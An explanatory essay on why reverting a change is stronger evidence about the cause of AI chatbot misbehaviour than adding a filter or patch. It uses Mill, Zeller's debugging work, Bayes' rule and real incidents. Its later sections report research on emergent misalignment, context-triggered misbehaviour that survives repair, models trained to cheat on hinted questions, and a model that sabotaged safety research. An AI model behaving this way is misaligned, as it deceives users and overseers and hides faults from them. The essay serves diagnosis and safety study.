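# Undoing a Change or Adding a Mitigation: What a Successful Fix Shows about the Cause of AI Misbehaviour

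## How does undoing a change differ from adding a mitigation?

When an AI chatbot starts to misbehave after its release, the company that runs it can undo a recent change, such as a new version of the model or a new line in the model's instructions. This is a reversion, which engineers also call a revert or a rollback. The company can also leave its recent changes in place and add something that suppresses the behaviour, such as a limit on the length of conversations or a rule against a certain subject. This is a compensating mitigation, because it makes up for a fault that may still be there. Either can end an incident, but they support different conclusions about what caused it.

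Developers have publicly used both. In early 2023 Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its new Bing chatbot, which many users knew as Sydney, after long sessions had made it behave erratically (TechRadar, *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing's ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*). In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because the new version flattered users and fuelled their anger (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). Elon Musk's company xAI twice blamed changed instructions for the conduct of its chatbot Grok in 2025. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*), and in July it praised Hitler (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*).

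### The parts a developer can change

An online chatbot has several parts, which its developer can change separately. The most basic part is the model's weights, the billions of numbers, set by training, that turn an input text into a prediction of what comes next. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the continuation of documents such as news articles and forum threads. Post-training then turns this predictor into an assistant. At OpenAI, post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI tests many small adjustments to this process one by one, then combines them into a single updated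 model. The changes in this bundle are released together and, if necessary, rolled back together.

The system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation, is separate from the model's weights, so the developer can edit it without retraining the model. Claude's apps use one to supply current information and encourage certain behaviours, according to Anthropic's *System prompts*. Anthropic revises this prompt from time to time, but the revisions do not apply to the API, the interface through which outside programs call the model directly. The same weights can therefore produce good behaviour in one product and bad behaviour in another.

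The serving software runs the model's weights. It sends each request to a server, keeps track of the conversation and picks each next word from the probabilities the model computes. Faults in this software can look like faults in the model. In August 2025, some users who asked Claude a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and Anthropic traced the problem to a server misconfiguration (*A postmortem of three recent issues*, 2025). Filters are separate programs that inspect incoming messages or outgoing answers and block some of them. The outermost layer is the product's limits and defaults, such as how many messages a user may send in a session or how long the model reasons before it answers.

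The cause of a complaint about "the model" can be in any of these layers. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, reported that it had become less intelligent and more forgetful. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic described three separate causes, none of them in the weights: a lower default for reasoning effort, a caching bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning, and a line in the system prompt that set a word limit on answers.

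According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers also combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of one does less harm, a strategy called defence-in-depth. This is sensible, but it complicates diagnosis because a safeguard at one layer can hide a fault at another, which engineers call masking.

A developer can restore most parts of an AI system exactly, including the weights, system prompt, code, filter rules and settings, if it has saved every version and knows which ones ran together. However, it can restore the weights only as a complete set. To undo training on one reward signal, the developer has to return to an older model or train again without that signal.

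A rollback can restore a configuration exactly without restoring the conditions under which people first observed it, because users ask different questions and traffic shifts. For example, one of Anthropic's bugs in 2025 sent some requests to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model when it appeared on August 5. In the worst hour of August 31, two days after a routine change in how Anthropic balanced the load between servers, it affected 16%, although the bug itself had not changed.

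### A test that sorts the fixes

The two kinds of fix differ in whether they return the system to a configuration that people have already observed in use. A reversion undoes a specific earlier change and restores the baseline, the configuration before that change, for which there is some record of how often the misbehaviour occurred. A compensating mitigation leaves the suspected cause in place and adds something new to prevent, block or hide the behaviour, which creates a combination with no such record.

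Engineers often use "mitigation" more broadly. In *Generic mitigations*, an essay on handling outages, Mace (2020) uses it for any action that reduces the impact of a breakage, and calls rollback the most common general-purpose example. But she describes rollback as a return to a "known-good state", which her other examples, such as blocking a troublesome user, moving traffic elsewhere or adding machines, do not involve.

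| Fix | Does it restore an observed configuration? | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the previous model version | Yes, if the prompt and filters also match the earlier ones | Reversion, usually of a bundle |
| Deletion of a recently added prompt line | Yes, if the rest of the prompt is as it was | Reversion |
| Deletion of a prompt line together with new wording elsewhere | Only in part | Mixed |
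| New limit on turns in a conversation | No | Compensating mitigation |
| New prompt rule against the behaviour | No | Compensating mitigation |
| Refusal patch: further training that makes the model decline certain requests | No | Compensating mitigation |
| Shutdown | No, since nothing runs | Neither |

The same type of fix can be a reversion or a mitigation, depending on the system's history. Microsoft's cap of 5 turns per session and 50 per day, announced in *The new Bing & Edge*, was a compensating mitigation because it was new to the product. A cap can also be a reversion. In *Deployment corrections*, a catalogue of what developers can do about a dangerous model after release, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) imagine a company that raises the number of prompts a user may send per hour. Customers then build automated agents on the model, some of them for a political destabilisation campaign,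 and the company restores the old limit. This returns most customers to the baseline, but not emergency services and other critical users, whom the company exempts.

A refusal patch, like a cap, produces a model that nobody has used before. The old ability may survive in that model, even though the patch alters the weights and so may look like a deeper repair than a cap. O'Brien and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train refusals, steers a model away from dangerous outputs but does not directly remove a dangerous capability.

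The same edit can be a reversion for one model and less than a full reversion for another. Anthropic added the word-limit line to Claude Code's system prompt on April 16, 2026, and removed it on April 20. For Opus 4.6 this was a reversion, because people had used that model in Claude Code without the line since February. Opus 4.7 came out the same day the line was added, so the public had never used it in Claude Code without the line, and the only evidence of how it would behave that way came from Anthropic's own tests.

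Repairing a bug fits neither definition. Anthropic corrected its caching bug without going back to the older software or leaving the fault in place under a patch. The feature was supposed to clear old reasoning once, after an hour's idleness, but it had never worked that way in public before the fix. In such a case, evidence about the cause has to come mainly from the code, where the engineers can point to the instruction that ran on every turn instead of once. A fix can also be only partly a reversion. In July 2025, xAI removed outdated instructions from Grok and "refactored the entire system" in the same repair.

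### Three questions about the cause

People who ask what caused an incident may want to know why the behaviour began when it did. The answer is the trigger, the change or input that set the behaviour off. They may instead want to know why the model can behave this way at all. The answer is its underlying disposition, which is whatever in the trained model makes it able and inclined to misbehave once triggered. Or they may want to know who was at fault.

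Google's template for a postmortem, the written review that follows an outage, has separate fields for root causes, trigger and resolution. In Google's *Example Postmortem*, which describes an invented incident, a search engine for Shakespeare's works fails for 66 minutes after the discovery of a lost sonnet. The trigger is the rush of visitors. One root cause is a defect that was already in the program. Each search for a word that Shakespeare never used leaked a little of the machine's resources, which nobody noticed while such searches were rare. Engineers end the outage by adding ten times the capacity and putting the new sonnet into the index, but the leak still needs a separate repair. Someone who knew only that extra capacity had ended the outage might well conclude that the service had been too small.

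Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on thousands of postmortem reviews from 2010 to 2017, lists the triggers of outages separately from their root causes. Releases of new program code triggered 37% of outages, and configuration changes triggered another 31%. The root cause was software in about 41% of cases and a failure of the development process in about 20%. Because changes trigger most outages, engineers suspect the latest change first, but they still have to look for the root cause after finding the trigger. The data come from ordinary online services, so the percentages may not carry over to chatbots.

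In a chatbot, the disposition is much harder to find than a leak in a search engine, because nobody wrote it as code. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers one theory of where it comes from. On this theory, a model has to learn to simulate the many characters who appear in text, including fictional ones, to predict text well. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant, without fundamentally changing what sort of thing it is. Anthropic's shorter account for general readers, also titled *The persona selection model*, describes an experiment that supports the theory. Researchers trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, and it also began to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When they explicitly asked for the cheating during training, the desire for world domination did not appear. On this theory, that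 is because cheating implies a malicious character only when nobody asked for it.

Anthropic is confident that this theory is an important part of the explanation, but less sure that it is complete or that it will stay true as post-training grows. Whether or not the theory is right, deleting a line from a system prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so whatever in them made the model respond to that line as it did is still there.

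What caused a misbehaviour is also a separate question from who was at fault. After the Grok episode of May 2025, xAI attributed the replies to an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt that broke its internal policies. xAI was making a claim about cause, that the edit produced the replies, and a claim about fault, that someone made the edit without permission. The edit would presumably have had the same effect on the model if a manager had approved it. As *Postmortem Culture* explains, Google writes "blameless" postmortems, which identify contributing causes without indicting any person or team.

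### Why responders choose one fix over another

People who respond to an incident usually want to stop the harm rather than settle any of these questions. Mace argues that a team should judge itself by its time to mitigate, and that the main advantage of a general-purpose mitigation is that a team can use it before fully understanding the outage. She still asks for a minimum of diagnosis first, because a team that moves traffic away from a server broken by a new release will face the same problem half an hour later, when the next server receives that release.

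Speed and safety can also conflict. OpenAI edited GPT-4o's system prompt late on a Sunday night because that was quick, then began the full rollback on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Shutting a model down is the surest way to stop a behaviour, but it is often the most disruptive because other companies' products may depend on the model. O'Brien and colleagues add that a developer may also have to withdraw older versions if it is unclear whether going back to one would solve the problem.

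Evidence about the cause is therefore a by-product of a fix, and some fixes provide very little. In September 2025 Anthropic rolled back a change to the way its servers selected words, after confirming that the change had harmed answers from one model, Haiku 3.5. It then rolled the change back for Sonnet 4 too, although extensive investigation had failed to reproduce the bug there. The second rollback was a reasonable precaution, but it provided almost no evidence about the cause, since the engineers had no confirmed failure in Sonnet 4 that they could watch disappear.

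## Why does undoing a change show that it made a difference?

Suppose a chatbot has answered questions politely for months. On Monday its developer adds a line to the system prompt, and on Tuesday users post screenshots of the chatbot insulting them. On Wednesday the developer deletes the line, and the insults stop. Most people would conclude that the line contributed to the insults. They would be comparing the period when the line was in the prompt with the periods before and after, when there were no insults. If the three periods were alike in every other way that matters, only the line can explain the difference.

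A factor like this is a difference-maker, meaning that its presence changes whether, or how often, the behaviour occurs, other things being equal. This is a weaker claim than most people make when they call something "the cause", and it is easier to establish.

### Mill's method of difference

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *A System of Logic* (1843), called this kind of reasoning the method of difference. It compares a case in which something happens with a case in which it does not, where the two differ in only one circumstance. If that circumstance is present only where the thing happens, then it is the effect of the thing, its cause, or an indispensable part of its cause. In the chatbot example, the circumstance is the new line and the thing that happens is the insults. Everything else about the chatbot and its users is the same in both cases. The line came before the insults,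 so it cannot be their effect, and by Mill's rule it is their cause or an indispensable part of their cause.

In one of Mill's examples, an experimenter takes a bird from its cage and immediately plunges it into carbonic acid gas (carbon dioxide). The bird suffocates. Nothing else that could suffocate it had time to happen, so after one or two repetitions the experimenter can be sure that the gas was responsible.

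Mill contrasts this with the method of agreement, in which an investigator looks for what many cases of the same thing share. People who gather screenshots of a chatbot's insults are using this second method. Every screenshot may come from the new version of the chatbot, but so does every polite conversation that week. Mill also objects that one effect can have several causes. Two insults might have different origins, and the circumstance they share might have played no part in either. He therefore thought that a single case that removes a suspected factor is worth more than any number of cases that contain it. One good comparison without the new line would be much stronger evidence against it than a thousand more screenshots.

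The method of difference does not have this weakness, but its conclusion is narrow. Mill claims only that A was the cause, or an indispensable part of it, "in this instance, at least". The same effect may have a different cause in other cases. A deleted line may have caused this week's insults but not last year's, and deleting it does not guarantee that the insults won't return.

### Why the second disappearance matters

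By Tuesday the developer in the example already has the two cases that Mill asks for, one without the line and one with it. But the developer suspected the line only after the insults appeared, and engineers who look back for a change after an incident will always find one at a company that releases several a week. With the revert, the developer identifies the suspected cause before seeing the result, and the insults would continue if the suspicion were wrong.

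The end of the insults also rules out explanations that their start leaves open. A popular forum might have published a trick for provoking the chatbot on the same Monday, or a news story might have brought in ruder users. Either could explain why the insults began. But the trick would still be on the forum on Wednesday, and most of the new users would still be there, so the insults should have continued after the developer deleted the line. To explain both changes, another cause would have to start when the line was added and stop when it was deleted. That can happen, but it is less likely than a coincidence at the start alone.

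The two comparisons also support slightly different claims. The first shows that adding the line was enough, in Monday's circumstances, to start the insults. The second shows that the insults still depended on the line on Wednesday. The first claim can be true without the second, just as a match can start a fire that keeps burning after the match is taken away. If the insults had continued after the deletion, the line might still have started them, for example by filling the chatbot's saved notes about its users with hostile remarks that it went on reading. A successful revert is therefore stronger evidence that the change made a difference than a failed revert is that it didn't.

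According to Mill, when many cases of an effect share a circumstance A, the "decisive experiment" is to leave A out of one of them and see whether the effect still occurs. Removing a change also often gives a cleaner comparison than adding it did. A faulty prompt line may have been in use for weeks before anyone noticed what it did, and much else can change in that time. The developer knows exactly when they deleted the line, so they can measure the behaviour just before and just after.

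Developers tend to revert a change when complaints are at their peak, and a peak usually subsides whatever anyone does, so the insults might have stopped without the revert. Developers could check this by putting the line back in a test setting and seeing whether the insults return.

### What has to stay the same

Mill thought that his method belonged mainly to the laboratory, since nature seldom provides two cases that differ in only one respect. A public chatbot falls between the laboratory and nature, because the developer has almost complete control over the software but almost none over the people who use it. A revert counts as an experiment only if nothing else relevant changed, the restored configuration is identical to the old one, and the developer measured the behaviour in the same way throughout.

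Mill's condition that nothing else changed exempts circumstances already known to be irrelevant. The mix of users and questions is relevant, however, and it could have changed even in the day or so that the GPT-4o rollback took, for example if a news story had attracted curious users. Changes inside the company can be just as misleading. If an engineer at Anthropic had released something unrelated on the day of the load-balancing change in August 2025, they would have seen failures multiply soon afterwards and might well have blamed their own release.

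Mill also saw that an effect can come from the way a change is made rather than from the change itself. A rollback may involve restarting the servers, which can clear stored data and cut off long conversations. Either of these might stop a chatbot from misbehaving. The developer can test for this by restarting the servers without changing the version.

On the interventionist account of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward (2015) defends, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or the probability of Y. An intervention must set X directly, overriding whatever normally determines it. It must affect Y only through X, if at all, and must not coincide systematically with other causes of Y. In the usual example, a barometer's reading falls before a storm, but pushing the needle back up would not prevent the storm, so the reading is not a cause of it.

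The account belongs to a family of theories that treat causes as "handles or devices for manipulating effects", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and manipulability* (2008). It allows for changes in probability, so it suits a chatbot that insults one user in 500 better than Mill's method, which deals only with whether an effect occurs. Unlike Mill's method, it also shows what is wrong with a messy revert. If the revert includes a restart that clears the chatbot's stored data, the lost data could affect the behaviour independently of the suspected change. If the company adds a filter in the same hour, or announces the fix so that people stop trying to provoke the chatbot, those changes could also improve the behaviour.

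Critics object that such accounts are circular because they define causes in terms of interventions, and to intervene is already to cause something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this objection at length. It is serious for anyone who hopes to explain causation in terms of something else, but Woodward presents his account as a contribution to method, and for an engineer the circularity is harmless. To know that deleting a prompt line was a clean intervention, the engineer has to know what else the deletion affects, for instance that it leaves the weights unchanged. The engineer can know that without yet knowing whether the line causes insults.

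It can also be hard to tell whether the old configuration is really back. In *Isolating Cause-Effect Chains from Computer Programs*, Andreas Zeller (2002) describes a method for comparing a failing run of a program with a working one, and warns that the relevant difference may lie outside the program. For example, both runs may refer to an open file by the same number, even though the number stands for a different file in each. A chatbot that searches the web raises the same problem. Its developer can restore last week's model and prompt, but the search may now return news articles that quote the chatbot's insults from this week.

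Measurement is perhaps the easiest condition to overlook, because companies often learn of misbehaviour from complaints. Complaints rise when the press takes up a story and fall when a company announces a fix, even if the chatbot behaves no differently. A better measure is to put the same questions to the chatbot before and after the revert and judge the answers by the same standard. Rare misbehaviour takes many questions to detect. If one answer in 500 is insulting and the revert changes nothing, there is about an 82% chance that the next 100 answers will all be polite. With 1,500 answers, that chance falls to about 5%.

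Zeller is strict about what counts as the same failure. In one experiment he studied a crash in a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. He counted a test as a failure only if the compiler crashed at the same point, reached through the same chain of calls. If the compiler exited normally, the test passed. He recorded any other result as unresolved. Chatbot developers could use this third category too. A chatbot stops insulting users if it goes offline or begins to refuse every question, but in both cases the test is unresolved, and the developer has learned nothing about the suspected change.

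### One line in 178,000

Zeller's best example of a revert comes from his own software, DDD, a graphical front end for the debugger GDB. Programmers use GDB to stop another program while it runs and inspect what it is doing. DDD sends commands to GDB and reads the replies. Zeller recounts in *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (1999) that the two stopped working together when GDB moved from release 4.16 to 4.17. If a user told DDD to start a program with certain arguments, such as the name of a file to open, the program no longer received them.

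Between the two releases, GDB's developers had changed 178,000 lines. Zeller had no record of the order of the changes or of which lines belonged together, so he had a computer group the lines into 8,721 separate changes. Rebuilding GDB after applying a change took 370 seconds on average, so testing the changes one at a time would have taken 37 days. Instead, he used WYNOT ("Worked Yesterday, NOt Today"), a program that tests groups of changes and keeps narrowing the search.

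Most of the early tests were unresolved, because an arbitrary mixture of two releases seldom makes a working program. After 470 tests and 48 hours, a single change remained. Zeller then ran the search again with related changes grouped by directory, file and shared names. The second search took 289 tests and 20 hours, and it ended at the same line.

The line held help text that described the "arguments" to give a program in release 4.16 and the "argument list" in release 4.17. GDB used the same words when DDD requested the current arguments, so the start of its reply changed from "Arguments to give program" to "Argument list to give program". Zeller concedes that the new reply was grammatically correct and the old one was not, but DDD could not parse the new one. When he put the old wording back, DDD worked again. A later version of DDD could also parse the new wording.

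Zeller's definitions make it possible to state exactly what a successful revert shows. Let C be the set of all the changes between yesterday's program, which works, and today's, which fails. Any selection of these changes is a configuration. The baseline is the empty configuration, with none of the changes applied. A set of changes c is failure-inducing if no configuration that contains it passes the test:

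for every c′ such that c ⊆ c′ ⊆ C, test(c′) ≠ pass.

The whole release counts as a failure-inducing set, but the programmer already knows that the release fails. Zeller therefore searches for a minimal failure-inducing set, meaning that no smaller selection of changes from it produces the failure.

Suppose that a developer removes one change, d, from today's program, and the program then passes the test. The passing configuration contains every change except d. Any set of changes that leaves out d is therefore part of a configuration that passes, and cannot be failure-inducing, so every failure-inducing set must contain d. In Mill's terms, d is an "indispensable part of the cause". This does not show that d would produce the failure alone, since it may do so only in combination with another change. If the developer removes several changes together and the program passes, the result shows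 only that every failure-inducing set contains at least one of them.

When Zeller put back the old line, he created a version of 4.17 that had no history of use. Returning to release 4.16 would also have cured the failure, and it would have restored a program with a known record, but it would have left 8,721 possible causes. A developer who undoes only part of a release therefore learns more about the cause but gives up some of the assurance that comes with a configuration people have already used. Deleting a prompt line avoids this choice only if nothing else has changed since the developer added it.

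### Two cures for one failure

Zeller's search does not support the idea that the GDB developers were at fault, although his paper opens with the complaint "The GDB people have done it again." The developers had corrected the grammar of a message, and DDD depended on its exact wording. The reversal is compatible both with the view that a front end should not break when a sentence improves and with the view that a new release should not disturb the tools that depend on it.

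The philosopher Peter Lipton's work on contrastive explanation helps to show why. Lipton held that explaining why one thing happened rather than another requires citing a causal difference between the two cases, meaning a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the case where it did not. The reworded line explains why DDD failed with release 4.17 rather than with 4.16. DDD's way of reading replies does not, because it was the same with both releases. But suppose that another front end had looked only for the text between the quotation marks, and so had worked with both releases. DDD's way of reading replies would then explain why DDD failed with 4.17 when the other front end did not, because both received the new wording but read it differently.

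Mill explains how to compare two cases, and Woodward explains which changes make the comparison fair. Under Lipton's condition, the choice of comparison also determines which cause an investigator can find. An investigator who reverts a change is always comparing a system with the change to one without it, and so can identify as a cause only something that differs between them. Zeller reports the same limit in his method, which can isolate part of a program's state as a cause only if that part differs between the failing run and the working one.

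Undoing a change does not test causes that were present throughout. Mill illustrates this with a pendulum. An experimenter can carry a pendulum away from a mountain and measure how much the mountain had disturbed its swing. Nobody can carry it away from the earth, so the method of difference cannot show that the earth makes it swing, although the earth does. Similarly, when a developer reverts a line in a chatbot's prompt, the weights stay the same, so the revert does not test the chatbot's underlying disposition. Mill also observes that some causes do not produce an event but give a thing the property of producing it later. Someone who mixes sulphur, charcoal and nitre does not cause an explosion, but makes a mixture that will explode in the right circumstances. Training works on a model in much the same way, so reverting a prompt line may remove what triggered the misbehaviour while leaving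 the disposition that training produced.

People still tend to call the latest change "the cause". Mill thought this habit had no scientific basis. He argued that the cause of an event is, strictly speaking, the whole set of conditions that together produce it, and that people choose one of them according to what they are discussing. They often choose the condition that arrived last, because it is an event, while the others were already in place. A revert encourages this habit because it tests a recent change.

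Sometimes the latest change is the mistake. Zeller's 1999 paper also describes a failure in DDD itself. Release 3.1.1 showed an error message when given the name of a missing file, but release 3.1.2 crashed. Zeller needed 12 tests and 58 minutes to trace the crash to one change. The new code used a part of the program that DDD had not yet set up, so the line that made the difference was also one that a programmer would want to correct.

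In the compiler crash from Zeller's 2002 paper, by contrast, the code that made the difference had nothing wrong with it. A short program made the GNU C compiler crash, and when Zeller removed "+ 1.0" from the program, it compiled normally. The bug was in the compiler, which rearranged the sum and used the same piece of data twice where it needed a separate copy, creating an endless loop. Zeller points out that a programmer could have prevented the crash by avoiding the addition, by avoiding the step it led to inside the compiler, or by breaking the loop. All three would have worked equally well for this crash, but programmers prefer a repair that also prevents similar crashes and keeps everything else working. That preference cannot come from the test. Zeller concludes that a computer can find a cause automatically, but that "the fault is in the eye of the beholder", meaning that people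 have to judge which cause to call the fault.

Zeller's earlier paper with Cleve, *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* (2000), is less careful. It argues, in agreement with Mill, that only an experiment can establish a cause, by removing the circumstance and seeing whether the failure goes away. But it adds that when a programmer corrects an error and the failure disappears, this proves that the error was the cause. In the DDD case, restoring the old wording in GDB stopped the failure, and so did upgrading DDD. By this reasoning, the two fixes would prove both that GDB's wording was the cause and that DDD's way of reading it was. Both were indispensable parts of the cause, but neither fix shows which program contained the error.

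The two fixes also differ as evidence. The reversal restored one line to its earlier wording, so its success was evidence that the change to that line had caused the failure. The upgrade left the new wording in place and changed DDD to handle it, which makes it a compensating mitigation. It was probably the better repair, since DDD could then work with the new GDB as released. But a user who knew only that the upgrade had worked could not have told whether GDB had changed at all, or whether DDD had contained an unrelated bug from the start.

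## Why does a mitigation that works say little about the cause?

Suppose the developer of the insulting chatbot had left the new prompt line alone and installed a filter instead. The filter blocks every insulting answer, so the insults stop. They may have come from the new line, an old fault in the model's training, or a trick that users had learned from a forum. The filter would have worked in all of these cases, because it responds only to the words of the answer.

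How much a mitigation reveals about the cause depends on where it acts. The weights, the prompt, the serving software and the user's message all affect an answer before it reaches a filter, so a filter that works doesn't show which of them caused the misbehaviour. A limit on conversation length, like the one Microsoft imposed on Bing, reveals slightly more, because it stops only behaviour that takes a long conversation to develop.

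Mace argued for general-purpose mitigations because a team can use them before it fully understands an outage. But if a mitigation would work whichever theory of the cause is right, its success doesn't show which one is.

### The label that Google removed

In 2015 Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer, found that Google Photos, which sorts pictures by what they show, had labelled photos of him and a friend as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped using the label, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023). Google blamed a shortage of photos of Black people in its training data, and an executive promised longer-term work on recognising dark-skinned faces.

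In May 2023 the New York Times tested the app on 44 images. The app found the cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although some of the images showed primates. A Google spokesman said the company had decided that the benefit of such labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

The block was almost certain to work, because an app that never uses a label cannot put it on a person. It would have worked equally well if the training data had been balanced and the fault had come from, say, the way the app handled poorly lit pictures. Eight years without a repeat of the error were therefore no evidence for Google's explanation. Because of the block, users would also have seen no difference if a newer version of the software had learned to tell people from gorillas.

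A block does not even show that there was a fault. The New York Times found the same gap in Apple Photos, where a search for "gorilla" returned only pictures containing the word, such as one of Gorilla Tape. Apple declined to comment. It may have been hiding a mistake of its own or trying to avoid repeating Google's.

It is unclear whether Google's gorilla block remains in place in 2026, but Google Photos still uses blocks of this kind. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) reports a user's complaint that searches for "cannabis" and "marijuana" found nothing. A search for "hemp" then brought up the user's pictures of cannabis flowers. The app could evidently find the plant, so the obstacle had to be the search word.

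### What each fix does to the odds

Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a belief, makes it possible to compare the two kinds of fix in numbers. For two competing hypotheses, A and B, and a piece of evidence, E, it says:

P(A given E) / P(B given E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E given A) / P(E given B).

The left side is the odds of A against B after the evidence. The first fraction on the right is the odds before it. The second fraction, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the evidence was under each hypothesis. If it was equally probable under both, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

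In the chatbot case, let A be the hypothesis that the insults depended on the recent change, the new prompt line. Let B be the hypothesis that something older caused the insults and they would have happened without the line. The probabilities that follow are invented. Suppose the developer initially considers A and B equally likely.

If A is true, reverting the change will probably stop the insults. We can assume a probability of 0.9, since some effects may linger, such as hostile remarks in the chatbot's saved notes. If B is true, the insults should continue, but there is perhaps a 0.1 chance that they stop by coincidence. If they stop, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9, so the odds become 9 to 1 and the probability that the change was responsible rises from 50% to 90%.

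Now suppose the developer installs the filter. It has a 0.95 chance of ending the insults if A is true and a 0.90 chance if B is true, a little lower because the developer wrote it with this week's insults in mind. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, so the probability of A rises from 50% to about 51%. The filter's success is weak evidence about the cause because the filter is far more likely than the revert to end the insults if B is true.

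A successful revert is also much weaker evidence about the cause if public provocation was already dying down. If this decline raises the chance that the misbehaviour stopped by coincidence from 0.1 to 0.5, the likelihood ratio of a successful revert falls to 1.8, and the probability that the change was the cause rises to only 64%.

Before engineers try a fix, some causes are usually more likely than others. Google's *Introduction*, the first chapter of its book on running large online services, estimates that changes to a live system cause roughly 70% of outages. The chapter gives no data for this, but in Google's collection of postmortems, new code and configuration changes together triggered 68% of outages.

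| Fix that ended the insults | Chance of success if the recent change did it | Chance of success if something older did it | Likelihood ratio | Belief in the recent change, starting from 50% | Starting from 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revert | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 90% | 95% |
| Revert while provocation is dying down | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 64% | 81% |
| Filter | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% | 71% |

A developer may be 70% confident that a recent change caused the misbehaviour before installing a filter. If they then blame the change because the filter worked, they are mostly repeating what they already believed.

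The 70% is also easy to misuse because it covers all changes together. Elsewhere in the chapter, Google counts a new type of user traffic as a change, which no developer can revert. If a company made four equally suspicious changes in one week, each would start with a 17.5% probability of being the cause. A successful revert of one, with the same likelihood ratio of 9, would raise its probability to about 66%.

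### Experiments with a planted cause

In a real incident, nobody can look up the true cause to check whether a fix correctly indicated it. Researchers can do this by planting a fault in a model and then trying to remove it. Many of these experiments use emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues discovered in 2025. They trained a model on code with security holes, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

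Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced this fault in GPT-4o by training it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then tried to repair the model with two kinds of harmless material. After 35 training steps on secure code, with four examples per step, 0.1% of the answers counted as misaligned, which amounted to one ambiguous case. Correct health advice, which has nothing to do with programming, worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of the answers misaligned after the same number of steps.

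Good health advice repaired the model, but bad health advice had not caused the damage. Someone who knew only about the repair might reasonably have blamed bad health advice, since Wang and colleagues found that it also misaligns GPT-4o.

Neither repair restored the original GPT-4o, and the two repaired models differed in a way that the standard questions did not reveal. The one repaired with secure code was less likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with health advice. The researchers suggest that training on the original subject may reverse more of the earlier training, while training on another subject mainly suppresses its spread. They found the difference only because they knew the model had been trained to write insecure code and tested for that again.

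Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether any misalignment remains after such a repair. They made GPT-4o misaligned by training it on insecure code, then trained it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to eight standard questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When the researchers asked the same questions but instructed the model, in a system prompt, to format its answer as a Python string (a piece of text inside a program), the rate of misaligned answers rose about tenfold, to 0.41%, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

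Only four answers in a thousand were still bad, and two of the eight questions produced most of them. These failures are better evidence about the cause than the improvement is, because bad behaviour persisted in prompts resembling code, which pointed towards code as the cause. The good behaviour in ordinary conversation was compatible with almost any cause.

This pattern was much stronger when the researchers used another proposed mitigation, mixing harmless examples with the bad ones from the start. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the ordinary questions, but 22.3% of the time with the coding prompt. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip,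 but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. According to Dubiński and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic had found a similar dependence on context in 2025 in a model trained further with human feedback.

A mitigation can even become a trigger for the behaviour it was meant to prevent. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 innocuous-looking answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as a preference for Wagner, mixed with about 3,000 harmless examples. When they asked the resulting model its name in the format of those 90 answers, it claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. To prevent this, they repeated the training with a system prompt that gave the 90 answers an innocent explanation: "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the new models almost never claimed to be Hitler without that sentence in the prompt, but nearly always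 did with it. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often had the same effect. An investigator who traced the failure to the sentence would have found the mitigation but not the original cause, which was the 90 answers.

A fix can also remove more misbehaviour than the cause added. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint, such as a claim that a senior researcher had named the answer. They measured how often a misleading hint turned a right answer into the wrong one. For the open model GPT-OSS-20B, this rate rose from 26.1% before the training to 70.3% after it. They then trained the model on 1,000 hinted questions with honest solutions, and the rate fell to 5.9%, well below where it had started.

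Undoing the training that planted the cheating would have returned the rate to about 26%. The mitigation suppressed both the planted cheating and a weakness the model already had, so the size of the improvement did not measure how much damage the planting had done. After the model was trained on 6,000 unrelated reasoning problems, the rate rose again to 11.1%. The figures cannot show whether the planted cheating or the original weakness had returned.

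Another of their methods trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, directly away from its cheating answers. Its cheating rate fell from 71.9% to 0.6%, but it then answered fewer than 1% of the hinted questions correctly, so Zeller would have recorded this test as unresolved.

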